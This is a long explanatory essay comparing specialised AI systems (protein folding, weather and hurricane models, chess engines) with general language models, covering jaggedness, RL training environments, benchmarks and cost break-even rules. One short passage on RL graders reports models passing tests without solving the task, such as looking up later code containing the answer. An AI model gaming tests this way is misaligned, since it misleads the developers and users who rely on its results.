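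Meta trained ESMFold's network to fill in missing letters in protein sequences, much as a language model learns to fill in or continue text. The network learned much of what AlphaFold gets from comparing related sequences, so ESMFold doesn't need to search a database for them. It is generally less accurate than AlphaFold but much faster, and Meta used it to predict the structures of more than 600 million proteins.

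There is much less evidence about what general models can do without such a tool. In a 2024 study, Ille and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write out the coordinates of single amino acids and, with the help of a mathematics program, of a short helix, one of the most common shapes in proteins. The results were usually close to measured structures, but GPT-4 made occasional errors and did poorly on more complicated molecules. A 2026 model would surely do better. But a helix is a regular pattern that appears in textbooks, whereas the shape of an unfamiliar protein with 300 amino acids depends on thousands of interactions.

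A fair test of whether a general model can predict protein structures would use unpublished structures, as CASP does, because the model's training data may include information about well-known proteins. It would also have to stop the model from running a specialised program. A current general model with access to a computer can install Boltz-2 and report its prediction, which is useful to a biologist but does not show that the model can predict structures itself.

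General models may still change how biologists use these systems. Fortune reports that Jumper went on to study how proteins bind to each other and to drugs, and was also interested in language models as tools for science. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

### Weather

Until a few years ago, the best weather forecasts all came from supercomputers that divided the atmosphere into boxes and used physical equations of motion and heat to calculate how the air in each box would change. The European and American models, which forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have long favoured, take hours to produce a forecast, according to *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025).

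A learned forecast model replaces the equations with a neural network. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which the company published in 2023, shows the basic method. It covers the globe with about a million grid points, roughly 28 kilometres apart at the equator. At each point it has 227 numbers, such as the temperature, wind and humidity at different heights. Given the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, the network predicts the state six hours ahead:

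*X*(*t* + 6) = *f*(*X*(*t*), *X*(*t* − 6))

*X* is the complete set of numbers at a given hour and *f* is the network. The program then uses its own prediction as the current state and repeats the calculation, producing a ten-day forecast in forty steps.

Training uses about 40 years of recorded weather. The network predicts what happened next from many points in that record, and the training procedure adjusts it to reduce the error. A small error in one step carries into the next, so developers also train the network on several steps in a row. WLRN's *‘Big leap forward’* (2025) compares the method with the way ChatGPT learns to predict the next word. The two systems otherwise have little in common, since ChatGPT can answer questions while a weather model only moves a map of the atmosphere forward in time.

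No forecast can be certain, so forecasters want a range of possible outcomes. Google DeepMind's current model can produce 1,000 scenarios for one storm by running many times with slight variations. If the storm crosses the same stretch of coast in most of them, forecasters can be more confident in a warning. Learned models make this practical because each run takes minutes, and some can run on a desktop computer. WLRN quotes an estimate that traditional models use 10,000 to 100,000 times more time and energy than learned models.

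The learned model also predicts hurricane paths more accurately. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, a November 2026 report from the news agency AFP, describes results that Google DeepMind published in Nature in August. On average, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. An extra day matters a good deal to a city deciding whether to evacuate.

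Google DeepMind's AI model predicted storms' paths better than every other publicly available model in the 2026 hurricane season up to 6 September, according to James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center. His comparison covered the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Five days ahead, the model was up to 30% more accurate than the center's official forecasts, which human experts produce after studying many models. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported Franklin's figures in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

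A month later, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. One storm proves little, but this result fits those for the season.

The model's record on intensity, the strength of a storm's winds, is less impressive. Freedman reports that it had the best record for both path and intensity in the 2025 Atlantic season, and that it helped forecasters predict three days ahead that Hurricane Melissa would rapidly strengthen before reaching Jamaica. In 2026, however, it was only about level with the official intensity forecasts, according to Franklin's figures. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a program that combines several models and corrects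 their usual errors.

In *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity* (Kieu, 2026), atmospheric scientist Chanh Kieu attributes the problem to limited data. Global records contain millions of examples of how large weather patterns develop, but they are too coarse to show the details that make a storm strengthen. Many storms intensify over the open ocean, where there are few instruments, and satellites cannot scan the full three-dimensional structure of every hurricane. Simulations can fill the gaps but contain errors. In September 2026, Hurricane Polo grew from a tropical storm to a Category 5 hurricane in 24 hours, and networks have few detailed records of such events to learn from.

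An AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storm paths very well in 2025, but Lowry reports that its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past averages. In August 2026 its developers added a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms.

Forecasters need consistency as well as accuracy. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, Google DeepMind's model had smaller errors on average than the official forecast, but its predicted path jumped back and forth between runs, while the official forecast moved steadily east. The National Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because local officials cannot order an evacuation in the morning and cancel it in the evening.

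The physics models have therefore lost their lead at predicting paths, but forecasters still use them. The learned models can now predict tomorrow's weather from today's, but they still depend on physics models for much of their data. They are trained on past weather records made by combining measurements with a physics model, which fills in the places where nobody took a measurement.

### Features that protect a specialised system

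In all three fields, most of the data is not ordinary text, inputs and outputs have a fixed form, success is easy to measure, and users need answers very quickly or in very large numbers.

| Field | Input | Output | Test of success | Scale of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Pieces on 64 squares | A move | The result of the game | Millions of positions per second |
| Protein structure | A sequence of amino acids | Coordinates of atoms | A measured structure | Hundreds of millions of proteins |
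| Weather | About 236 million numbers (GraphCast) | The same numbers six hours later | The weather that follows | Up to 1,000 scenarios per storm |

Of these features, an exact test of success probably protects specialised systems least. It lets developers train a specialised system on millions of examples without paying people to judge each answer, but it helps developers of general models in the same way, as it did for OpenAI's o3 in programming contests.

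Unfamiliar data is often a temporary obstacle. Chess players have recorded their games as text for centuries, and the chess-trained Llama model shows how far a language model can get by training on these records. A protein with 300 amino acids has roughly 2,400 atoms, leaving out hydrogen, so describing its structure takes about 7,200 coordinates. A general model can already write that many numbers but has difficulty getting them right, and training on public protein structures might help a great deal.

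Hurricane intensity is different because most of the measurements needed to forecast it do not exist, and more training would not supply them to either a general or a specialised system. A specialised system can gain an advantage if its owner has private measurements, but loses it if the owner shares them.

The quantity of weather data is a more lasting problem for a language model. Each step of a GraphCast forecast contains 236 million numbers. If a language model could write each number as a single token, at about $10 per million tokens (roughly what Gemini 4 Carbon cost in Lines of Action), the 40 steps of a ten-day forecast would cost more than $90,000, and 1,000 scenarios would cost more than $90 million. Developers could avoid this by giving the general model an extra part that reads and writes weather maps directly, but that part would be doing the job of a specialised weather model.

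Chess has a similar problem. At the lowest price above, Gemini 4 Carbon costs a little under a cent per move. If it had to evaluate the 3,000 positions that Stockfish examines in a few thousandths of a second, at the same price for each position, a single move would cost about $26. More training could make its evaluations as good as the engine's and still leave it too expensive to use for search. Falling prices will reduce these costs, but they also make specialised systems cheaper to run.

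Specialised systems can use little computation because their inputs and outputs have a fixed form. Stockfish's network doesn't have to process written instructions, so its designers could make it tiny and reuse much of the calculation from one position to the next, since a move changes only a few squares. A general model chooses each chess move with a network that also encodes knowledge of law and cookery. Even if the general model is equally accurate, this wastes computation wherever people need the same operation billions of times. The waste hardly matters to someone who wants advice on a single move, and a model that also explains the move may be worth the extra computation.

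Specialised systems don't have to contain much hand-written expertise. KJZZ quotes Lowry as saying that most people who develop AI weather models are software engineers, not meteorologists. AlphaFold 3's final stage uses a method from image generation, and ESMFold learned from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Stockfish's search still contains a good deal of chess knowledge, but its evaluation network learned from examples. These systems mostly follow Sutton's advice to use general learning methods, though each does only one job.

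A specialised system can also lose to a broader one within its own field. In 2026, Google DeepMind's model predicted the path and intensity of hurricanes better than HAFS, the National Weather Service's set of detailed physics models built specifically for hurricanes. Ferran Alet, who leads Google DeepMind's work on cyclones, told AFP in November 2026 that Google uses the same model for hurricanes and everyday weather, although WLRN had described the version released in 2025 as storm-specific.

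## Why general models are strong at some tasks and weak at others

General models are also very strong at some tasks and weak at others. GPT-5.5 is better than a small OpenAI model from 2023 at most things, but far worse at chess. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this unevenness "jagged intelligence", and people now usually call it jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

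The savant metaphor fits such a model better than it fitted earlier machines, but the model has gaps where few people would. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence", and argue that neither an obvious blunder nor a high IQ score shows whether a system has general intelligence. An IQ test may indicate wider abilities in people but not in machines.

### How training produces uneven ability

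Some of the unevenness starts in pretraining. The internet holds a vast amount of text about popular programming languages and almost none about how one particular laboratory prepares its microscope slides. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, discussed the problem with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever said that developers pretrain on all the data they can get, so they hardly have to choose what to include, and that more pretraining improves a model at everything "more or less uniformly". But when a model makes a mistake, it is very hard to tell whether the training data happened to include too little text on that subject.

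Reinforcement learning gives developers far more choice. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks the major new stage of training in 2025. Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI laboratories and the startups that supply them how it works. A developer needs an environment, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program, and a set of tasks for the model to do in it. Each task has written instructions ("make a table of revenue by region") and a grader, which might compare the model's table with a correct one.

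Reinforcement learning tends to widen the differences in skill that pretraining left. If every attempt at a task fails, training has no success to reinforce, so the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. A batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success if the success rate is 2%, but only a 6% chance if the rate is 0.1%. A weak skill can therefore improve quickly while a nearly absent one stays the same. Developers can partly solve this problem by mixing easy and hard tasks, since some tasks that were impossible at first become solvable as the model improves.

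The grader also determines what the model learns. A grader that only runs tests gives the same reward to every program that passes, even though some are much easier to maintain than others. Models also learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, for example by looking up a later version of the code that contains the solution. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that preventing this was their main concern.

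Developers then have to decide which tasks to build or buy. One founder said that laboratories care most about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", which is why office tasks such as filing expenses and updating customer records were growing quickly. Sutskever suspected that researchers also, less deliberately, take inspiration from public benchmarks when they design the training, because they want a new model to look good on them at release.

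Some common kinds of work get little attention as a result. In a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, who runs the training-data company Mercor, said that most people estimate 60% or 70% of their tasks involve dealing with someone else, but that about 1% of AI tests measure this. Both figures are rough impressions, but a gap that large would matter even if they were quite inaccurate. Foody also said that developers mostly don't train agents on tasks longer than ten hours.

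### What developers pay for practice tasks

Barber and Denain collected these typical prices.

| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | $20,000 |
| A simple copy of a website | $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a product such as Slack | $300,000 |

A customer that wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much. One supplier estimated that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing to train on each task, so a badly made task can waste more money than it cost.

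Total spending is harder to establish. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. But *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, put the company's spending with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments at only tens of millions of dollars a year, though rising fast.

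Mercor's accounts give a firmer figure for 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models (general models that others adapt). These companies therefore paid one supplier roughly $560 million in six months, although some of that was for evaluations and other kinds of data. By June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year. Contractors receive 60% to 70% of what it bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

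Foody said that experts worked 2.5 million hours for Mercor in the second quarter, about as much as 4,800 people working full time. He also said that some leading laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month, and gave $2,000 as a price for a legal task. An order of that size at that price would come to $100 million a month. Mercor's entire revenue in June was about $167 million, so most large orders must be smaller or cheaper.

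Even so, developers spend much more on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI alone would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

### Poor generalisation or good business

Sutskever told Patel that developers need so many tasks because models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and practice at one task does too little for the others. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thought models were like an extreme version of the first, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more.

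Sutskever accepted that people learn to see and move quickly because evolution prepared them, since both abilities mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and evolution had no time to prepare anyone for those. He inferred that human brains use some better general principle of learning, which engineers could in theory copy.

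Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, saw the developers' spending as evidence for the same view. People do not practise with every piece of software they might use before starting work. If developers expected their models to learn on the job soon, they would have little reason to pay to teach them Excel. Patel also described a dinner with a biologist, who had to judge whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, and an AI researcher, who said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argued that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, so building a training programme for each would cost more than it was worth.

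The economic explanation for the same spending is that developers train models in skills that customers will pay for and that a grader can check. On this view, they would do so even if models learned quickly, because teaching a skill once costs less than having millions of copies learn it separately. Patel accepted this for common tools such as web browsers, but argued that most jobs depend much more on skills specific to one company.

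Patel also argued that automating AI research does not require teaching a model to make slides, so the fact that developers teach this skill shows that they do not expect automated research to solve the problem for them soon. But a developer can sell slides this year, and the revenue helps to pay for the research. The spending is compatible with both good and poor generalisation, so it is weak evidence for either. It would be more useful to know what happens to skills that nobody trained.

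Early language models learned to translate and summarise without being trained separately for either. Practice tasks now cover law, spreadsheets, medicine and software, and training on enough of them might likewise produce a general skill at working through unfamiliar problems.

In a small example described by Foody, Mercor trained GLM 4.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on 1,800 tasks from its own collection of professional work. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. Its scores also rose on two other tests of professional work, one of which lacks the large folders of documents used in training. Gains elsewhere were slight. Mercor sells these tasks, so it has a strong incentive to publicise a success, but the pattern resembles the one in controlled experiments, where training helped related fields much more than distant ones.

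The comparison with pretraining is weakest on cost. Billions of people wrote the text on the internet for their own reasons, and developers got most of it for very little. A million practice tasks at $1,000 each would cost $1 billion, and even a million may cover only a small part of what people do at work.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as would be expected if training in one field improved performance in the rest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranked models on many benchmarks and compared each pair of rankings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

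Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains. The first sum, or component, explained about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it resembles the g-factor that Spearman found in people.

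The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and other tasks that take many steps, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title, and the five lowest were from OpenAI.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but customers want all of them, so developers do all the work. Epoch AI tentatively treats Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Claude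 had overcome that weakness by November 2026, when it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic may have worked on mathematics in the meantime.

A strong general factor can arise without any transfer. Suppose a developer trains its models on mathematics and law separately and raises their score in each by 20 points a year. The models score 20 and 30 in the first year, 40 and 50 in the second, and 60 and 70 in the third. The scores are perfectly correlated, although training in one subject did not improve the other. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models show higher correlations for this reason. Comparing models of the same age and size would be a fairer test, but it would leave few models to compare.

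*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that in psychology, general intelligence refers to correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities someone has. A model could therefore be good at a thousand things with no general factor behind them. The difference might not matter to a buyer, but it would to a developer, who has to pay for every improvement in the contingent world. Epoch AI concludes that models in that world would keep improving broadly as long as developers could afford to keep training them on everything.

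### ARC-AGI-3 and open-ended research

Researchers can test untrained skills by inventing tasks that no developer has seen. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a model into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. At launch, people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

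| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in the software around the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard software threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. François Chollet, who devised the test, accepted such settings as fair if the developer offered them to all its customers and had not made them for ARC-AGI-3. A gap of 30 points or more between two runs of the same model means that some jaggedness comes from the software and can disappear without new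 training.

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra completed 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person who had solved them, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. The standard run reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* cost $26,000.

This is the best evidence so far that models can handle unfamiliar problems without training on each one, but it is not conclusive. A game with a definite win is easy to grade, so a developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar games without seeing the ones in the test. ARC Prize cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove that a model had reached AGI, because the games are limited, closed worlds.

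Teams also built systems specially for the foundation's annual contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with a system that anyone can download and run offline. This is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, though the two systems may have played different games.

Results are much worse where success is hard to define. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a verifiable task, because others can check a proof, however difficult it is. In the researchers' first tests of open-ended work, leading AI agents carried out AI research and wrote papers about it, but expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

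One round of rejected papers cannot show whether the gap is growing, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models. Developers are also extending training to tasks that nobody could check automatically in 2024, though this costs money. For a legal memo or a set of slides, an expert can write a list of criteria, as a teacher does for an essay, and a second model can use the list to grade each attempt. Original research is harder to grade this way because the expert would have to know in advance what a good discovery looks like.

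### Gans's model of uneven knowledge

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, built a mathematical model of how jaggedness affects the people who use AI. It places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number, which rises and falls along the line like very rough ground. The AI has the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing straight lines between those points.

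For a task at position *x*, between known points at *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is:

σ²(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*)/(*b* − *a*)

The error is zero at the known points and greatest halfway between them. It is 0.5 in the middle of a 2-metre gap and 2 in the middle of an 8-metre gap. The average error across a gap is one-sixth of its width.

Gans compares this to a bridge that alternates between 2-metre and 8-metre spans, with the known points as its pillars. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the journey on the long spans, so the average length of the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, a user's tasks fall in the wide gaps more often than the average gap would suggest. When the known points are scattered completely at random, this effect doubles the expected error.

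Whether the AI is worth using depends on how well the user can tolerate mistakes. Gans sets the value of using it for a task at 1 − σ²/*q*, where σ² is the expected error and *q* is high if mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. Not using it has a value of zero. If *q* is 1, a buyer judging by the 5-metre average would expect an error of 5/6, or 0.83, and a gain of 0.17 per task. But users actually face an error of 6.8/6, or 1.13, and so lose 0.13 per task. A buyer who cannot see the gaps should therefore decline the product, even though it looks good on average.

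A buyer who knew where the AI was reliable would do much better with the same AI. By Gans's formula, it is worth using everywhere on the short spans and within about 1.2 metres of each pillar on the long ones. That covers 43% of tasks, and using the AI only for those brings an average gain of 0.24 over all tasks.

Doubling the number of known points halves both spans, to 1 metre and 4 metres. The average error falls to 0.57, and the buyer can now profit from using the AI for everything. But most of the journey is still on the longer spans, so the AI is as uneven as before relative to its average error. Gans offers this as a reason surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

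This persistence follows from the assumption that a better AI model adds known points without changing the pattern of gaps. A developer that buys practice tasks for its AI model's weakest areas is filling the widest gaps first, which Gans treats as a separate kind of investment. In Gans's model, adding known points can never make an answer worse, but in practice a newer AI model can be worse than an older one at some tasks, as GPT-5.5 is at chess. Users who have learned where one version is reliable may have to learn again when the next is released, and Gans shows that such learning is slow when there are many kinds of task.

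### Why a high average may not satisfy a buyer

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) applies the argument to organisations that choose AI by its benchmark scores. Each organisation's mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's, so its results will be worse than the benchmark suggests if the system is worst at the tasks the organisation does most.

Suppose a benchmark covers ten kinds of task equally, and a general model gets 98% right on nine of them and 60% on the tenth, which is reading handwritten insurance claims. Its average is 94.2%. If handwritten claims make up 80% of an insurer's tasks and the other nine kinds make up the rest, the insurer would get 67.6% right with the general model. A specialised system that reads claims with 90% accuracy and can do nothing else would average 9% on the benchmark. But if the insurer used that system for claims and the general model for everything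 else, it would get 91.6% right. For a company that rarely handles such claims, the benchmark understates the general model's accuracy, and the specialised system is of little use.

The insurer could also have staff check the general model's readings, or train a general model further on its own claims. Gans recommends that organisations examine their own mix of tasks before choosing, and that developers publish scores for each category of task so that buyers can apply their own weights.

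Jaggedness matters little to someone who can quickly spot a bad answer and ask again. It creates the most demand for specialised systems where mistakes are serious and hard to notice, as with drug doses or legal liabilities. Users can also tell more easily which tasks a specialised system does reliably, because its maker sells it for one purpose and can test it thoroughly for that. The system still has to be better at that purpose than the latest general model, and the model Bloomberg built for finance soon lost that advantage.

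Mercor expects many companies to want models of their own. In November 2026 it announced that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) wrote that businesses could start from a capable open model and train it for their own work with a fraction of the resources that the leading developers need. According to the Chinese report, Mercor predicts that developers of foundation models will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Mercor gave this forecast to investors, and it depends on companies finding that general models still have gaps in the areas where those companies do most of their work.

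## When a specialised model is cheaper

A company can send every request to a general model and pay for each one, or it can pay once to build a specialised model, usually by fine-tuning a small one, and then spend less on each request. If both do the job equally well, the choice depends mainly on how many requests the company expects.

### The break-even rule

Let *F* be the fixed cost of building the specialised model, *g* the cost of each use of the general model and *s* the cost of each use of the specialised one. For *n* uses, the general model costs *g* × *n* and the specialised model costs *F* + *s* × *n*. Each use of the specialised model saves *g* − *s*, so specialising pays when:

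*n* > *F*/(*g* − *s*)

If *F* is $90,000, *g* is 1 cent and *s* is 0.1 cents, each use saves 0.9 cents and the company breaks even at 10 million uses. If it replaces the specialised model after two years, it needs about 13,700 uses a day to break even. The table shows how the break-even point changes when costs fall.

| Change | *F* | *g* | *s* | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $90,000 | 1 cent | 0.1 cents | 10 million |
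| Both running costs fall tenfold | $90,000 | 0.1 cents | 0.01 cents | 100 million |
| The building cost also falls tenfold | $9,000 | 0.1 cents | 0.01 cents | 10 million |
| Only the general model's running cost falls tenfold | $90,000 | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents | Specialising never pays |

Cheaper computing therefore favours the general model, even when both models' running costs fall by the same proportion. The specialised model is still 90% cheaper to run, but saving 90% of a small bill may not cover the cost of building it. Lower building costs favour the specialised model.

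The rule so far assumes that both models are equally accurate. If each mistake costs *c*, and the general and specialised models make mistakes in fractions *a* and *b* of their uses, the rule becomes:

*n* > *F*/(*g* − *s* + *c*(*a* − *b*))

Suppose a mistake costs $1 to fix. If the general model makes three mistakes per hundred uses and the specialised model makes two, the extra accuracy saves 1 cent per use, which is more than the saving on running costs. The threshold falls from 10 million uses to about 4.7 million. If the error rates are reversed, the specialised model loses 0.1 cents on every use and never pays for itself. Where one mistake can cost thousands of dollars, a small difference in accuracy matters far more than the price of running either model.

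### Prices in 2026

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it generates. The table uses autumn 2026 prices from Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse* and Thoughtworks' *When the best model stops being the best*. The last two columns assume that each use takes 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, and that the alternative is the specialised model above, with *F* at $90,000 and *s* at 0.1 cents.

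| General model | Price per million tokens (input/output) | Cost per use | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | 3 cents | 3.1 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 | 1.2 cents | 8.2 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2/$10 | 0.6 cents | 18 million |
| Meta's Muse Spark | $1.25/$4.25 | 0.34 cents | 38 million |

The right comparison for a planned specialised model is the cheapest general model that does the job well enough. A company that compares it with the most expensive one will overestimate the benefit. Many buyers seem to be moving to cheaper general models. Big Technology cites figures from the spending-management company Ramp showing that the most advanced models' share of AI spending fell from 53% to 45% during August 2026. Ramp's chief economist said the competition came from other American models, not from Chinese or open ones. The share has gone up and down before,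 so one month is weak evidence of a trend.

Better instructions can also reduce costs without any training. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted the instructions to each model on a banking benchmark and, in one setup, sent difficult cases to a larger model. His cost figures leave out developers' time, which belongs in *F*. The method also requires a way to tell successful attempts from failures.

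The cost per use can rise even as token prices fall, because agents work through many steps. Thoughtworks cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. Suppose a task that cost 1 cent now costs 10 cents. A specialised model that cuts the cost by 90% then saves 9 cents per use, and the threshold in our example falls to a million uses.

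### Distillation and small models

The main way to lower *s* is to use a smaller network. For each token, a network does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter it uses, so a model with 2 billion parameters does about a hundredth of the work of one that uses 200 billion. A small model cannot hold as much knowledge or as many skills, but sorting customer complaints requires little of either.

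Distillation trains the small model on a strong general model's answers to typical requests. This can make the small model cheaper to build as well as to run. If people charge 20 cents to label an example, 300,000 examples cost $60,000. At the price in the table, Claude Opus 5.5 could label them for $3,600, although someone would still have to check a sample because the small model will also learn the large one's mistakes. According to Thoughtworks, a model with 770 million parameters has beaten one with 540 billion on a reasoning task, but that does not mean it could replace the larger model on other tasks.

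Developers can also use fewer examples. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method Google developed for detecting unsafe advertisements. The method selects the examples most worth labelling, which cuts the data needed for fine-tuning by orders of magnitude. The remaining labels have to be very good, so each may cost more.

In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha tested a small specialised model in real use at Airbnb, the holiday-rental company where they work. Airbnb checks whether users' content breaks its pricing and payment rules before publishing it. Its engineers fine-tuned Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model that anyone can download, on hundreds of thousands of examples, then compared it with general models on 10,000 others.

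The measure of quality was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags). Fine-tuning raised the small model's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902, about level with the best general models, which were much slower. Airbnb needs an answer within 200 milliseconds. The fine-tuned model took 35 milliseconds, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically took about 900.

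The specialised model also gave Airbnb more control over the balance between missing violations and blocking legitimate content. With short instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 82% and a recall of 96%. For every 1,000 items that broke the rules, it would catch 960 and block about 210 legitimate ones. A model with 90% for both would catch 900 and block 100 legitimate ones. Airbnb might prefer this, because it considers wrongly blocked content harmful. Engineers can change the balance in the fine-tuned model by moving the cut-off for its score, whereas with GPT-6.1 Sol they have to rewrite the instructions and test the result.

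The engineers chose the fine-tuned model's best cut-off using the same examples they tested it on, which slightly inflates its score. The general models also gained one to three points when given 2,700 words of detailed instructions. So Airbnb's case for specialising depends more on speed and cost than on accuracy.

At thousands of requests a minute, the leading general models would cost Airbnb about 100 times as much as renting the single graphics processor that runs its own model. Below about 15 to 30 requests a minute, the general models would be cheaper, because the processor's rent stays the same however few requests it handles. This comparison leaves out the cost of building Airbnb's model. If the processor rents for $2 an hour and a general model costs the same at 30 requests a minute, the general model would cost $200 an hour at 3,000 requests a minute. The saving of $198 an hour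 would cover a $90,000 building cost in 19 days. At 60 requests a minute, the saving would be only $2 an hour, and covering that cost would take more than five years.

Gibson and Elmalaha advise against fine-tuning for tasks that change from week to week, since the company would have to keep paying to retrain the model. Chenyu Zhao, a co-founder of Fireworks AI, told a conference in Helsinki that new products should start with an expensive general model, Inc. Russia reported. Zhao's rough threshold for adapting cheaper models is 10,000 to 100,000 users and an AI bill of $10,000 to $100,000 a month. A 90% saving would repay an outlay of $90,000 in ten months at the lower end and in one month at the upper end. Fireworks makes its money by adapting and running such models, so it has an interest in companies switching early.

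### Rare tasks

A company may use AI heavily and still have no single task that justifies a specialised model. An office with 1,000 kinds of task, each done 50,000 times a year, would use AI 50 million times a year, five times the threshold in the first example. But building 1,000 specialised models would cost $90 million and save $450,000 a year. If all 50 million uses were for one task, a single $90,000 model would save the same amount. Economists call a large collection of rare items like this a long tail, and it favours general models because no rare task saves enough to cover its own *F*.

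The best-known measurement of this problem, *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), predates today's general models. It examined which jobs that depend on vision would be worthwhile for American businesses to automate, using the rule above with a worker's wage in place of *g*.

The researchers searched a US government database of almost 20,000 work tasks and identified 420 that computer vision might perform, such as interpreting scans or checking that a tray holds the right items. They surveyed people who knew the work to find out how accurate a machine would have to be, and received an average of nine usable answers per task. They used these answers to estimate what a company would pay to adapt an existing vision model to the task and run it for five years. Engineering alone would cost $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year for maintenance. Data and computing were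 extra, and tasks that demanded more accuracy needed much more data.

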